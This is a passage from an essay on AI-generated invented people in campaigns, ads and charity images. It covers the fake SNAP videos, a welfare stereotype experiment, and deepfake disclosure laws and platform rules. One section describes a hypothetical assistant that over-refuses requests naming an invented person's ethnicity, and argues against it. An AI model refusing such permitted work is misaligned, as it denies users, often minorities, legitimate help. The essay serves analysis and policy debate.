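Labels may also affect what people think of the campaign that uses them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name a political issue that mattered to them. Each participant then read about a campaign that disagreed with them and wanted to contact them through either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot. The campaign's aim was either to inform them or to change their mind.

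People judged the chatbot more harshly on five of the six measures in both countries. On seven-point scales, its use lowered ratings of the outreach's acceptability by 0.58 points in the United States and 0.55 in Britain, and ratings of the organisation behind the outreach by 0.55 and 0.48. Willingness to take part, the sixth measure, hardly changed.

Participants also disliked being persuaded, whoever did it. In the United States, their sense that the campaign threatened their freedom rose by 0.87 points when it aimed to change their minds, but by only 0.19 when it used a chatbot. They seem to have seen the chatbot more as an improper way to campaign than as a threat. The chatbot affected their responses to the statement that this is "not how campaigns should operate" more than the persuasive aim did, although the researchers hadn't planned that analysis.

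The participants read a description of a chatbot but never used one, and nobody in the study pretended to be a nurse or a soldier. Readers might mind a declared illustration much less, since charities and advertisers have long used made-up examples. But if some of the penalty applies to item C, the campaign would lose goodwill with the honest version of Rosa's page and keep it with the dishonest version, at least until someone found out. Following a rule that only encourages labels would then be against campaigns' own interests.

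### Does tailoring help?

A campaign that invents Rosa can also invent a different supporter for each audience, or it can keep the same speaker and adapt the argument to each audience. These two practices are easy to confuse, and the evidence for them comes from different studies.

Adapting the argument to the poster had a tiny benefit in the Reddit experiment, which tested this directly. Replies written with a profile of the poster succeeded 18.0% of the time, against 16.8% for replies written without one. The 95% confidence intervals are 13% to 25% with a profile and 12% to 23% without, so the experiment could have missed a benefit of several percentage points or a small disadvantage. The profiles were also guesses, and the posts may already have contained much of the information the models needed, because people explain in them at length what they believe and why.

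Other experiments found more benefit from tailoring. Jaidka and Ahmed summarise a 2024 trial by Salvi and colleagues in which people changed their views more after debating a personalised language model than after debating a human. Without personalisation, the model's advantage shrank. Wack and Parry cite a 2024 study by Simchon and colleagues in which political advertisements tailored with AI were more persuasive than untailored ones. Tailoring may well help in some settings, but generic replies did very well in the Reddit field study, which is a reason to doubt that tailoring is essential.

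The South African experiment is more relevant to adapting the speaker to the audience, and it has one fragile positive result. That result was about how popular the movement seemed to Black viewers, and the effect on their own support was less certain. A campaign that invents a local supporter for each neighbourhood might therefore do more to make its cause look popular than to win converts.

Inventing supporters takes almost no effort, however. A volunteer could spend several weekends finding a nurse, a retired bus driver and a young father who all back rent control and agree to appear on a leaflet, and might discover along the way that bus drivers oppose the policy. An assistant can invent all three people in under a minute, but the campaign then learns nothing about what bus drivers think.

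## Can an invented person harm a real group?

In the autumn of 2025, during a shutdown of the US federal government, AI-generated videos of Black women abusing food benefits drew millions of views. The women were invented, but they seemed to belong to real groups. The benefits come from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), often called food stamps, which helps about 42 million Americans buy groceries. The shutdown threatened to stop their payments on 1 November.

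### The videos and the Fox story

KFF's *Fake AI-Generated Videos Perpetuate Stereotypes About SNAP Recipients* describes videos that typically show a Black woman arguing with shop staff about her benefits, stealing from a grocery store, or boasting about living on public money without a job. KFF, a health policy organisation that monitors social media, found several that got millions of views within days.

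Lead Stories traced one 15-second clip to a TikTok channel that posted it on 28 October. In it, a woman tells a reporter with a Fox 5 Atlanta microphone that she gets more than $2,500 a month in food stamps and sells $2,000 worth for $1,200 to $1,500 in cash. "That's why everybody's upset," she adds. The original post had an "AI-generated" label, but other accounts copied the clip without the label.

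HR Law Canada quotes the journalist Joe Wilkins, who reported that even clips with a clear Sora watermark got nearly 500,000 views on TikTok alone. When others pointed out that the clips were fake, some viewers replied, "But that is what is happening."

On 31 October Fox News published a story under the headline "SNAP Beneficiaries Threaten to Ransack Stores Over Government Shutdown". TheWrap's *Fox News Digital Falls for AI Videos of Fake SNAP Beneficiaries’ Complaints* reports that the story quoted several TikTok videos as real, including one in which a woman complains about her "seven different baby daddies". Fox later rewrote the story to say that AI videos of SNAP recipients were going viral, and added an editor's note admitting that the article had covered some apparently AI-generated videos "without noting that". Fox could have avoided the mistake, since Blavity reports that people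 had been calling out similar videos as fake for days. Wilkins, in *Fox News Falls for AI-Generated Footage of Poor People*, complains that in the rewritten story, which no longer presented the videos as real, Fox still tried to argue that SNAP spoils its recipients.

The videos misrepresent SNAP. Wilkins puts the average benefit at $177 per person per month, so the woman in Atlanta claimed to receive 14 times the average. According to HuffPost's *This Racist SNAP Video Is Everywhere Online*, 44.6% of adult recipients in 2020 were white, 27% were Black and 21.9% were Latino. White recipients were the largest group but less than half of the total, so HuffPost is wrong to call them a majority. Black Americans are more likely than white Americans to receive SNAP because a larger share of them are poor, so showing a Black recipient is not inaccurate.

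The misleading part is that she sells most of her benefits. According to a 2018 Congressional Research Service report cited by HuffPost, investigators had found fraud by a member of about 14 in every 10,000 households on SNAP. The true rate must be higher because some fraud goes undetected, but it would have to be many times higher for selling most of one's benefits to be typical.

### Why no likeness rule applied

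Lead Stories couldn't find a real woman or a real reporter behind the Atlanta clip, and a veteran of the television station didn't recognise the reporter. The clip therefore didn't misquote or defame any identifiable individual, and a rule about likenesses would have protected nobody. The station, whose name was on the microphone, was the closest thing to an identifiable victim.

OpenAI had blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr. that same month after his family objected, but the invented woman in Atlanta has no family to object for her. Axios' *Racist AI fakes are now a business* lists other precautions that companies pointed to, including Sora's watermarks and bans on slurs and graphic violence, and Google's policy against hatred and misinformation. But a video of a woman calmly explaining how she sells her benefits contains no slurs or violence. HuffPost asked OpenAI whether such videos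 broke its rules and got no answer.

One real person may have been harmed. HuffPost says that a video linked in the Fox story showed a real woman, and that someone had edited it so that viewers couldn't tell she was joking when she called her child the taxpayer's responsibility. Fox's rewritten story and Blavity both describe what seems to be the same video as AI-generated. If HuffPost is right, they mistook a real woman for an AI-generated one, and she would have a personal grievance of the kind that identity rules address, over both the edit and the denial that she existed.

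### From one woman to a whole group

Psychologists use the word "exemplar" for a single case that stands for a category in someone's mind. Few viewers know what share of SNAP recipients sell their benefits, so when they guess, they rely on the cases that come to mind, and a woman bragging into a microphone is easier to remember than "14 in 10,000". If she fits what they already suspected, they may treat her as confirmation. Tom Mould, a folklore professor who has interviewed SNAP recipients, told HuffPost that people share such stories as if to say, "Here's proof. See, I knew it."

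A real person can also be a misleading example. The "welfare queen", the stereotype behind these videos, goes back to Linda Taylor, a woman who defrauded the government in Chicago in the 1970s. Ronald Reagan cited her in his campaign speeches, but her crimes revealed almost nothing about other welfare recipients. With a video generator, nobody has to find a real case. The maker can choose the woman's ethnicity, number of children and exact words, and then produce twenty more like her.

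A label helps less here than it does with Rosa. The viewers who replied "that is what is happening" had already heard that the women were fake, but still drew a conclusion about real recipients. Axios describes someone who identified a video as fake and urged others to share it anyway because it supported their view of SNAP fraud. Labeling the woman in Atlanta an illustration might even suggest that she is typical.

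### The "Rhonda" experiment

In the late 1990s, the political scientist Franklin Gilliam tested how an invented welfare recipient affected white viewers. In Nieman Reports' *The 'Welfare Queen' Experiment*, he describes recruiting people at a Los Angeles shopping mall to watch an 11-minute newscast. Three of the four groups saw a story about Rhonda Germaine, a mother worried that new welfare laws would make it harder to look after her children. One group saw photographs of a Black Rhonda, another a white Rhonda, and the third no picture of her. The fourth group saw no welfare story. Gilliam told participants that the segment came from a recent news programme and explained the deception afterwards.

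Nearly 80% of the white participants who saw the Black Rhonda remembered her race correctly, compared with fewer than half of those who saw the white Rhonda. Those who saw the Black Rhonda were also 5% more opposed to welfare spending and 10% more likely to blame welfare on individual failings. We would expect these results if viewers took her as confirming the stereotype.

The other results fit less well. The white Rhonda increased negative views of Black people the most, by 12% compared with the Black Rhonda and by 23% compared with no picture. Seeing either woman also reduced opposition to welfare spending, compared with seeing no picture. Gilliam speculates about the reasons, but some of the differences may be noise. He mentions 136 people in the part of the study that tested recall. If about half of them saw each woman, chance could easily produce a gap of five percentage points.

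Rhonda was also a much more sympathetic character than the woman in Atlanta, since she didn't cheat or boast. If the result for the Black Rhonda is real, a picture of a worried Black mother was enough to make some white viewers less generous, even though nothing in her story was demeaning.

### Beliefs about who gets welfare

In *Race and Redistribution in the United States* (2022), Akesson, Hahn and colleagues studied whether beliefs about welfare recipients affect support for welfare. They ran two experiments in 2021 with 9,775 people in total, and defined welfare as a set of programmes including SNAP and Medicaid. On average, White respondents estimated that 38% of recipients were Black, and Black respondents estimated 35%. The true figure was about 21%.

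The researchers wanted to change these beliefs without lying. They found that the Black share of recipients varied a lot by birth month and year, so they could choose accurate figures that were unusually low or high. In the second experiment, one group read that 8% of such a subgroup was Black, and another read 52%. Participants then decided whether to donate to organisations that campaign for more welfare spending or for less.

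White participants who believed that more welfare recipients were Black supported welfare less. In the first experiment, each extra percentage point in their estimate of the Black share raised the share who gave to the anti-welfare organisation by 0.7 points. In the second, it lowered the share who gave to the pro-welfare organisation by only 0.1 points. If a video raised viewers' estimates by five points, the first result would imply a change of 3.5 points in the share who gave, and the second a change of half a point. I put more weight on the smaller number because the second experiment changed people's beliefs far more and so tested the relationship better, though the two numbers describe different donations.

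An accurate fact-check explaining that most SNAP recipients aren't Black may do little to restore support for the programme. Akesson and colleagues found that giving white respondents accurate figures on the racial make-up of welfare recipients didn't significantly change their support for welfare. Just asking them about recipients' race before they decided whether to donate reduced the share who gave to the pro-welfare organisation by 4.9 percentage points. The researchers suggest that a correction lowers people's estimates but also makes them think about race, and that these have opposite effects on support.

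### What nobody measured

No published study seems to have measured how the SNAP videos affected public opinion. KFF says only that they were "potentially contributing" to misconceptions. Axios says they "seemingly influenced" commenters to turn against the programme, but a person who writes "Free ride is over" under a video may have believed that before watching it. The news that week was also full of arguments about SNAP because of the shutdown, so even a drop in support would have been hard to attribute to the videos.

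The experiments test separate parts of the process. Gilliam used still pictures of a sympathetic mother, and Akesson and colleagues used statistics. Wack and Parry used AI-made speakers in their South African study, but they asked viewers about a political movement rather than the speakers' ethnic groups. No one has yet tested whether one AI-generated woman makes viewers think that more real recipients cheat. Researchers could do so by randomly assigning people to see the Atlanta clip, the same clip with a white woman, or neither, and then asking how many recipients they think sell their benefits.

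Some of the harm doesn't depend on changing anyone's mind. Mould told HuffPost that it is psychologically terrible for people on the poverty line to know that neighbours and politicians think they are lazy and immoral. Mould also said that stigma keeps some people from getting help they need. A recipient who watches one of these videos and reads the comments can feel humiliated even if every commenter already despised people like her.

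### Charities' invented poor

Charities also make pictures of invented poor people, usually with much better intentions. A photograph of a real survivor of abuse can expose her to danger or make her relive what happened. In 2023 Amnesty International illustrated a report on protests in Colombia with images it labelled as AI-generated. According to TechSpot, Amnesty wanted to protect the protesters' identities because the authorities were still trying to prosecute some of them. After critics objected, Amnesty withdrew the images and said it didn't want the criticism to become a distraction.

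In a report published in March 2026, researchers at the University of East Anglia examined 171 AI-generated images from 17 organisations. Charities' reasons for using such images included speed, low cost and creative flexibility, as well as safeguarding and dignity. Nearly 70% of the images were meant to look like photographs. Poverty was the most common theme, with 51 images, many showing children. Civil Society's *Rise in AI ‘poverty porn’ hurting charity sector, research warns* (2026) quotes the report's conclusion that charities were recreating "harmful tropes associated with poverty, race and vulnerability".

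Image generators probably contribute to this harm. *The elephant in the room*, a paper on global health images, argues that AI tools reproduce stereotypes of Africa because they learned from decades of stereotyped photographs. A charity that asks for "a hungry child" may get an image that resembles earlier charities' photographs. If the invented child is wearing a torn shirt, there is no parent to object, whereas a real child's mother might have insisted on a clean one.

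The researchers also looked at more than 400 public comments on the images. Of these, 141 were about the ethics or authenticity of AI and 122 about technical quality, while only 80 discussed the humanitarian issue. Some people welcomed AI as a way to protect vulnerable subjects, but others wanted a real witness. These counts would be more informative with a comparison to comments on ordinary charity photographs, since those comments may not discuss the cause much either. The comments also don't show whether people gave less money.

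Charities had labelled 85% of the images, but that figure may overstate how often they disclose AI use, because labelled images are the easiest for researchers to find and a good unlabelled fake may never enter the collection. Bracegirdle (2026) asked charity communications teams about their own practice and reached a much less favourable conclusion, which she states in her title, *Charities Are Using AI Images. Most Haven't Told Anyone*.

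IBT's *Why AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images need to be stopped* calls on charities to refuse all AI-generated stock images, whose makers have probably never seen the people and places they depict. Bond's *Artificial authenticity* (2026), written for international development organisations, does not call for a ban. It recommends stylised pictures over photorealistic ones, and suggests that the community depicted help write the prompts and approve the results.

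I think Bond's position is better, because a total ban would mean photographing some survivors for the sake of donors who want proof. But protecting a survivor's identity only justifies leaving out her face, not dressing her replacement in rags.

### What it would cost to refuse ethnicity

A cautious AI company might train its assistant to refuse to write about any invented person whose ethnicity the user specifies. The assistant would then write about a nurse named Rosa, but not if the user said she was Latina. The written rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't require such refusals, but a model could learn this kind of over-refusal by accident.

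If AI assistants avoided depicting invented members of real groups, minorities would bear much of the harm. A clinic that wants to encourage Black families to get tested for sickle-cell disease has a good reason to ask for a picture of a Black family. So does an advertiser who wants to stop showing only white people. Heley, Hom and Laestadius (2026), in *AI-Generated Images of Substance Use and Recovery*, note that health communicators increasingly use AI images because they are cheap, quick and easy to make, though the images can also stigmatise vulnerable groups. If a recovery service can't say whom it serves, it can't correct an image that misrepresents its patients.

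Image tools still depict ethnicity when a request doesn't mention it. *What does an AI-generated "cancer survivor" look like?* cites research that found these tools overwhelmingly drew surgeons as white and male, and that they may associate "poor" with darker skin. If an assistant with these biases refused instructions about ethnicity, users couldn't ask for a Black surgeon, and a request for a beggar might still produce a dark-skinned one. The rule might not even stop the SNAP videos, since a request for "a woman who sells her food stamps" could produce the stereotype.

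A refusal can also be insulting, as OpenAI decided about requests to change the look of someone's eyes. Refusing requests about some ethnicities more often than others would be worse, and testers can measure whether an assistant does this.

### Naming a trait and using it as evidence

A better rule would distinguish between giving an invented person a trait and using that person as evidence about everyone who shares it. "Rosa, 58, a Latina nurse, wants to stay in the city" gives Rosa an ethnicity, while "Rosa is behind on her rent again, like so many Latina tenants" uses her as evidence about Latina tenants. The woman in Atlanta is also used as evidence about her group, because she says "we" when she tells the reporter, "Folks say we're taking advantage, but that's how we get by."

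A useful test is what the audience would conclude about a stranger with the same trait. Readers of Rosa's page learn at most that some Latina nurses rent their homes, which they already knew. The Atlanta clip may lead its audience to conclude that the next Black woman who pays with a benefits card is probably a cheat.

Some claims about groups are true and useful. A leaflet might show an invented Black man deciding to ask his doctor about prostate cancer, because Black men have a higher risk of the disease. The leaflet is meant to lead readers to a conclusion about Black men, but medical statistics support that conclusion whether or not the leaflet shows anyone. No comparable evidence supports the boast in the Atlanta clip.

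Another check is to change the trait and see whether the argument changes. If Rosa became a Polish nurse, the case for rent control would stay the same. If the woman in Atlanta became white, the racial stereotype would be weaker, but the clip would still malign people on SNAP. The check has to cover every group the person seems to represent, because a filter that looks only for ethnicity would miss some of them. Changing the trait also may not remove the harm, since Gilliam found that the white Rhonda increased hostility to Black people more than the Black Rhonda did.

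Charity images are harder to judge this way. A single picture of a hungry child in a village doesn't misrepresent anyone, because some village children are hungry. The stereotype comes from seeing fifty such pictures and hardly any of the village's teachers or shopkeepers. An assistant that handles one request at a time can't detect that pattern, but the company behind it can, and could change what the model draws by default. The University of East Anglia researchers suggest building tools for charities, with warnings to users about stereotypes.

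No one can consent for a whole group in the way that King's family could object for him. Bond's idea of letting a community review the pictures is probably the nearest substitute, though the reviewers may not represent their neighbours. The rent-control campaign could similarly show Rosa's page to a few Latina nurses in an afternoon before printing it, and one of them might offer to appear instead of Rosa.

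## How do laws and advertising rules treat the two?

American law restricts a company that invents a satisfied customer more than a political campaign that invents a person. Rules on consent, reputation and elections give real people some protection in both advertising and political campaigns. The rules on invented people are newer, consist mainly of disclosure and consumer protection requirements, and usually apply only to commercial content.

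### New York's synthetic performers

New York has had a law specifically about invented people in advertisements since 9 June 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) defines a synthetic performer as a digital figure made with generative AI or other software to look like a human performer who is "not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer". If the mattress company generates a video of a woman waking up refreshed, it must conspicuously disclose that the advertisement contains a synthetic performer, even if she never speaks and the mattress is excellent.

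The law firm Croke Fairchild points out in *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) that the duty to disclose depends on whether a synthetic performer appears in the advertisement, not on whether the advertisement misleads anyone. Only people who don't exist trigger this duty, the reverse of rules that protect real people's identities. The law's purpose is still to prevent deception. The law firm MSK quotes the bill's justification that unlabelled synthetic performers and manipulated media "undermine one's ability to accurately distill fact from fiction".

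The disclosure duty applies only if the advertiser has actual knowledge that the performer is synthetic. An earlier version of the bill also counted what the advertiser's agents and employees knew, but legislators dropped that. If an agency puts a generated woman in the background of a mattress ad and never tells the mattress company, the company may owe no disclosure. Croke Fairchild notes that a company that keeps careful records of how it made its pictures may gain the knowledge that triggers the duty. The firm recommends keeping the records anyway, partly because deliberate ignorance looks bad in court.

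The law doesn't apply to audio advertisements, so a radio spot with an invented customer's voice needs no disclosure, though listeners may trust the voice as much as a face on screen. A printed quotation with no picture isn't covered either, because the definition requires a visual performance. The law also exempts advertisements that use AI only to translate a human performer's language, and the newspapers, broadcasters and billboards that carry an advertisement. Promotions for films, games and similar works are exempt if they use the synthetic performer in the same way as the work itself.

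The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The statute doesn't specify whether an advertisement that runs a thousand times is one violation or a thousand, so a national brand can't easily tell whether its total penalty would be trivial or serious. The statute also doesn't designate an enforcer or give private people an express right to sue. Croke Fairchild expects the state's attorney general to enforce it. At the end of August, the firm knew of no official guidance and no major lawsuit challenging the law.

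### Why Rosa falls outside it

The New York law imposes its labeling duty on a person "engaged in the business of dealing in any property or service" who makes an advertisement about that property or service for a commercial purpose. The rent-control campaign sells neither, so the law apparently wouldn't require a label if the campaign turned item B into a video with a generated Rosa telling viewers about her rent. A consultancy that made the video would be selling a service, but the video wouldn't be advertising that service. The law probably doesn't cover a charity appeal with an invented hungry child for the same reason.

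This reading rests on the wording alone, and a court might take a broader view of "commercial purpose" if, say, the campaign also sold T-shirts. But the wording is fairly clear. The reading fits badly with the bill's justification, which MSK quotes as saying that synthetic performers contribute to "a false news narrative". Political advertisements seem more likely to do that than commercial ones.

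Lookalikes are also hard to classify under this law. In *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements*, the law firm Cooley reads the definition as leaving replicas of identifiable people to other laws, such as those on the right of publicity. If the mattress company's generated woman happened to look like the tenant leader from item D, the leader's neighbours would recognise a real person, while everyone else would see a synthetic performer. The statute doesn't specify whose recognition counts. It also refers to a "natural performer" without defining "performer", and the tenant leader isn't one in the ordinary sense.

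### Invented customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, goes further than New York when an invented person endorses something. Its 2024 rule on reviews and testimonials prohibits businesses from creating testimonials that materially misrepresent whether the person giving them exists or used the product. The rule applies to text as well as video, so it covers printed quotations, which New York's law does not.

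Croke Fairchild warns that labelling an AI-generated customer as synthetic doesn't make her endorsement lawful, and that the possible penalties go well beyond New York's. The point about labelling seems right for a label such as "AI-generated performer". An avatar might be reading out a real customer's review, so viewers who see the label could still assume that somebody slept well on the mattress.

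The case is harder if the advertisement includes a line like the one in item C, saying that the customer is an illustration and not an actual buyer. The law firm considers the endorsement itself the violation, which suggests that no label would help. But if readers notice the line, it's hard to see how the advertisement misleads them about whether she exists. It could still mislead them about the mattress, for example if she says it cured her back pain.

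Unlike New York's law, the FTC rule prohibits deception, and it applies equally to a real actor who praises a mattress he never slept on. It doesn't cover Rosa's endorsement of a ballot measure, because it applies only to products, services and businesses.

### Permission and reputation

New York protects real people differently. Its Civil Rights Law has long required written consent to use a living person's name or picture in advertising, and the synthetic performer law leaves that requirement intact. Disclosing the use of AI does not remove the need for consent, according to Croke Fairchild, so if the mattress company generates a video of a well-known actor, it still needs his permission.

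On 11 December 2025, the day New York's governor signed the synthetic performer law, she also signed a companion bill amending the rules on digital replicas of dead performers. Mondaq, a website for legal commentary, describes the change as strengthening publicity rights after death. The holders of those rights, often heirs, can object to certain uses, much as Martin Luther King Jr.'s family objected to the Sora videos. So an advertiser in New York must label an invented performer, but may need permission to use a real one, even after the performer's death.

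Defamation law fits item A poorly because it protects reputation, and the invented sentence about nurses makes the mayor sound kind. She would struggle to show that it harmed her good name. The local landlord whom a leaflet quotes as telling tenants to be grateful has a better case. In American courts, public officials must also prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility, while a private person can usually win by proving less. The sentence in Claude's system prompt covers only public figures, even though American defamation law gives private people more protection.

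### State laws on political deepfakes

The United States has no federal law specifically on AI-made depictions in political advertising, so states have written their own. Public Citizen counted 31 states with such laws in July 2026, according to Pluribus News' *Midterms put deepfake election laws to test*. Axios' *Michigan confronts AI election deepfakes* (2026) cites a National Conference of State Legislatures count of about 29 states with laws in effect. Courts have blocked laws in California and Hawaii, which may explain the difference.

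*AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wiley, sorts the laws into three groups. Most require a label on deepfakes. Some states, including Maryland and Texas, prohibit realistic impersonations intended to deceive voters. Others, such as Montana and Virginia, give people a right over their own face and voice, so a candidate could sue much as a company sues over its trademark. Some states exempt political campaigns from laws of this third kind.

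Many of the laws apply only near an election. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* reports that most of these cover the final 90 days, while Texas covers only the final 30. Republicans released the synthetic video of James Talarico in March, and Ken Paxton's campaign released its fake Talarico in September, both more than 30 days before the November vote. A short window makes some sense if the worry is a fake that appears too late to rebut, but a video released months earlier may do as much damage by shaping a candidate's image.

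The rules on who can enforce these laws are also written for real victims. In most states, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, a depicted candidate can sue whoever paid for the advertisement. The mayor in item A could do so if the campaign put the sentence invented for her in a video, but Rosa can't sue because she doesn't exist. California's law let anybody sue over a deepfake, while in Maryland only the state can act. Either approach could in principle work for an invented person if the law covered invented people.

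### What the courts did about satire

*Kohls v. Bonta* is the best-known ruling on these laws. Christopher Kohls had posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement in which an imitation of her voice mocks her candidacy. He challenged AB 2839, a California law against deceptive election content, and in 2024 a federal district court temporarily blocked most of it. According to MultiState, the court found that the law was probably too broad and restricted protected political speech, including satire. Courts later overturned both the California law and Hawaii's.

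*AI Restrictions in Political Ads* attributes both defeats to missing exemptions for satire, but California's AB 2839 did allow parody if it carried a label in letters at least as large as any other text in the video. On Kohls's video, such a label would have filled the screen. Lawmakers therefore can't fix every overbroad ban by adding a label, because a large enough label can also suppress satire.

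A second California law, AB 2655, required large platforms to block deceptive political deepfakes. MultiState reports that this law was also blocked after Elon Musk's company X challenged it.

The surviving laws mostly exclude obvious parody, often by covering only depictions that a reasonable person would take for real. Like OpenAI's likeness clause, they require both a real person and a risk of confusion. Under such a law, a depiction of Gavin Newsom at the controls of a robotic party machine needs no label, but a believable video of the mayor does.

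### Could "a real individual" include Rosa?

Oregon's disclosure law requires a label on content that "a reasonable person would believe is of a real individual" because of how the figure looks, talks or behaves, if the events shown never happened. The definition is quoted in *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (VanderHart, 2026).

Read literally, this could cover a generated video of Rosa, because the test is what a reasonable viewer would believe, and most viewers would believe she is a real individual. The literal reading would even cover a generated crowd in the background. On a narrower reading, the words refer only to a particular person whom viewers would recognise. That is closer to what worried legislators, who, according to VanderHart, were thinking of fakes that show candidates doing or saying things they never did or said.

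The first investigations under the law could have tested this. Jonathan Lockwood, a Republican who lost a congressional primary in May 2026, had posted a series of unlabelled AI videos. One shows Oregon's governor, with glowing red eyes, and a congresswoman tormenting children in a Satanic ritual. Lockwood pointed to the law's exemption for satire, and it is hard to imagine anyone mistaking that scene for a recording. Another post, which appears to show black-clad rioters attacking Trump supporters in Portland, is much easier to believe, though it includes nobody viewers would recognise. A rule limited to recognisable people would therefore not cover the more deceptive post.

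In July, state officials were still investigating. If a court finds a violation, Lockwood could face a fine of up to $10,000. Mary Doyle, then a candidate in a different district, made the complaint, so in Oregon someone other than the person depicted can object.

A second Oregon investigation concerns a county candidate who may have used AI-generated images of herself. Since she would have consented to their use, the only possible objection is that voters were not told. Many voters seem to care about that. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports a survey of likely voters by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants. It found that 95% considered it unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said, and 84% objected to a campaign generating a voice that sounds like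 its own candidate, who would presumably have agreed.

Law trackers can be unreliable on whether a disclaimer makes a deepfake legal. MultiState lists Oregon among the states that prohibit deceptive deepfakes even with a disclaimer, but VanderHart and Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026) both describe the state's law as requiring disclosure. A campaign that relied on the list might drop a video it could legally have run with a label.

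### Rules for buying political advertisements

Rosa does come under the rules of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* covers ballot initiatives as well as candidates. It requires advertisers to disclose photorealistic images or video, or realistic audio, made with another company's AI tools if the content shows either a real person saying or doing something they didn't or "a realistic-looking person that does not exist".

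The second requirement is broader than the first. The campaign has to disclose a generated portrait of the mayor if it shows her doing something she never did. It has to disclose any generated portrait of Rosa because she doesn't exist, even in item C, where the page already labels her an illustration.

But the rule depends on how the campaign made the picture. If the campaign hires an actor to pose as Rosa, or buys a stock photograph of a real nurse, Meta requires no AI disclosure, even though readers get the same false testimonial. The rule doesn't cover the text of her story either, even if an assistant wrote all of it. Meta has also narrowed the rule from anything "digitally created or altered" to material that advertisers created or edited with third-party generative AI, so it no longer covers a figure made with conventional animation software.

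Since June 2026, Meta has also used software to detect AI-made material. When the software finds some, Meta adds an "AI Info" label to a panel that users open through a three-dot menu. Few people scrolling past Rosa's face will open that menu, and those who do will learn that AI helped make the picture, but not that Rosa is an invented tenant. Meta rejects advertisements if it determines that the advertiser failed to make a required disclosure, and may penalise repeat offenders.

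Google introduced a similar rule for election advertisements in November 2023. It required a clear and conspicuous disclosure when synthetic content inauthentically depicted "real or realistic-looking people or events", and it exempted minor edits such as cropping and colour correction. The phrase "realistic-looking people" covers Rosa, as Meta's wording does, but Google's version is less explicit. Under Meta's wording it is enough that the person doesn't exist, whereas under Google's someone has to decide whether a generated nurse who merely stands in a corridor is an inauthentic depiction.

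These private rules go further than most of the state laws. The First Amendment restricts only governments, so it doesn't stop a company from requiring a label. A company can also reject an advertisement without waiting for a victim to sue. However, its rules apply only on its own service, not to leaflets, television advertisements or the campaign's own website.

### The European Union's "existing persons"

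The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Croke Fairchild. Anyone who uses an AI system professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. The Act's definition of a deepfake includes the words "existing persons", which determine whether the duty covers a portrait of Rosa.

Meding and Sorge left open whether similarity to real people in general is enough to make an image a deepfake under the Act. The word "existing" in the definition counts against that reading. Every photorealistic face resembles people in general, so the word would be unnecessary if general similarity were enough. A portrait that resembles nobody in particular therefore probably isn't a deepfake under the Act, however many readers it fools. The argument for including such a portrait is that the rest of the definition is about false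 authenticity, and the portrait fully meets that part.

The background of the picture may matter more than Rosa does, because the definition also lists places and events. If the campaign shows her outside the city's actual hospital, or at a rally that really took place, the image resembles something that exists and could count as a deepfake for that reason. The same woman in front of an invented hospital might need no disclosure. Probably no one intended this result, but the wording allows it.

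Other parts of Article 50 apply whether the person in the content is real or invented. Companies that provide AI systems must mark synthetic output in a form that machines can detect. AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest also needs a disclosure, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. A campaign that reads Rosa's page before posting it, and puts its name to it, would probably qualify for the exception.

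Meta no longer accepts political advertisements in the EU, apart from voting information placed by election authorities, so the question rarely comes up for ads on Facebook and Instagram. It still comes up for websites and ordinary posts.

### How many advertisements carried a label?

The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks American political advertising, has counted advertisements made or enhanced with AI. *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), published on 4 September, reported at least 164. Of these, 69% had no AI disclaimer, and they accounted for 78% of the spending. The first count appeared in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), and Greenwood reports the October update.

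| Count published in 2026 | Advertisements | Spending | Share with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 48% |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 31% |
| Mid-October | 220 | more than $137 million | 27% |

After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gave a higher spending figure, citing the journalism institute Poynter. About 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

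The falling share of disclaimers doesn't prove that campaigns became less honest. In May the researchers relied heavily on news reports and on searches for advertisements with a disclaimer, and their coders had only just started looking for unlabelled AI images. As the coders caught up, the labelled share would have dropped even if campaigns hadn't changed their behaviour. Still, the October total has 56 more advertisements than September's and, judging by the percentages, only about nine of those had a disclaimer.

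A missing disclaimer also doesn't mean that somebody broke the law. Many of these advertisements ran in states that don't require labels, or outside the period when a law applied. Others may have used AI in ways that no deepfake law covers. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, notes that the uses range from replacing stock footage of things like a handshake to creating a candidate's likeness.

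That range matters because the published counts don't separate real people from invented ones. A generated handshake between two strangers and a fake speech by Talarico each count as one advertisement. The method probably finds fake politicians more easily, because journalists report on them and the coders watch for deepfakes, whereas an invented nurse in a kitchen looks like any other actor. The researchers say they catch the obvious deepfakes and miss less obvious uses. The number of invented people like Rosa in the 2026 midterms is therefore unknown, and the share of AI advertisements that feature them could be much higher than even a careful sorting of these 220 would show.

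## Is the line between real and invented people principled?

Most rules written by companies and legislatures protect the mayor better than they protect the readers of Rosa's page. This may be partly because a mayor has a press office and a lawyer to make complaints, while Rosa's readers may never find out that they have anything to complain about. But there are also serious arguments for treating real and invented people differently.

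### What only a real person can lose

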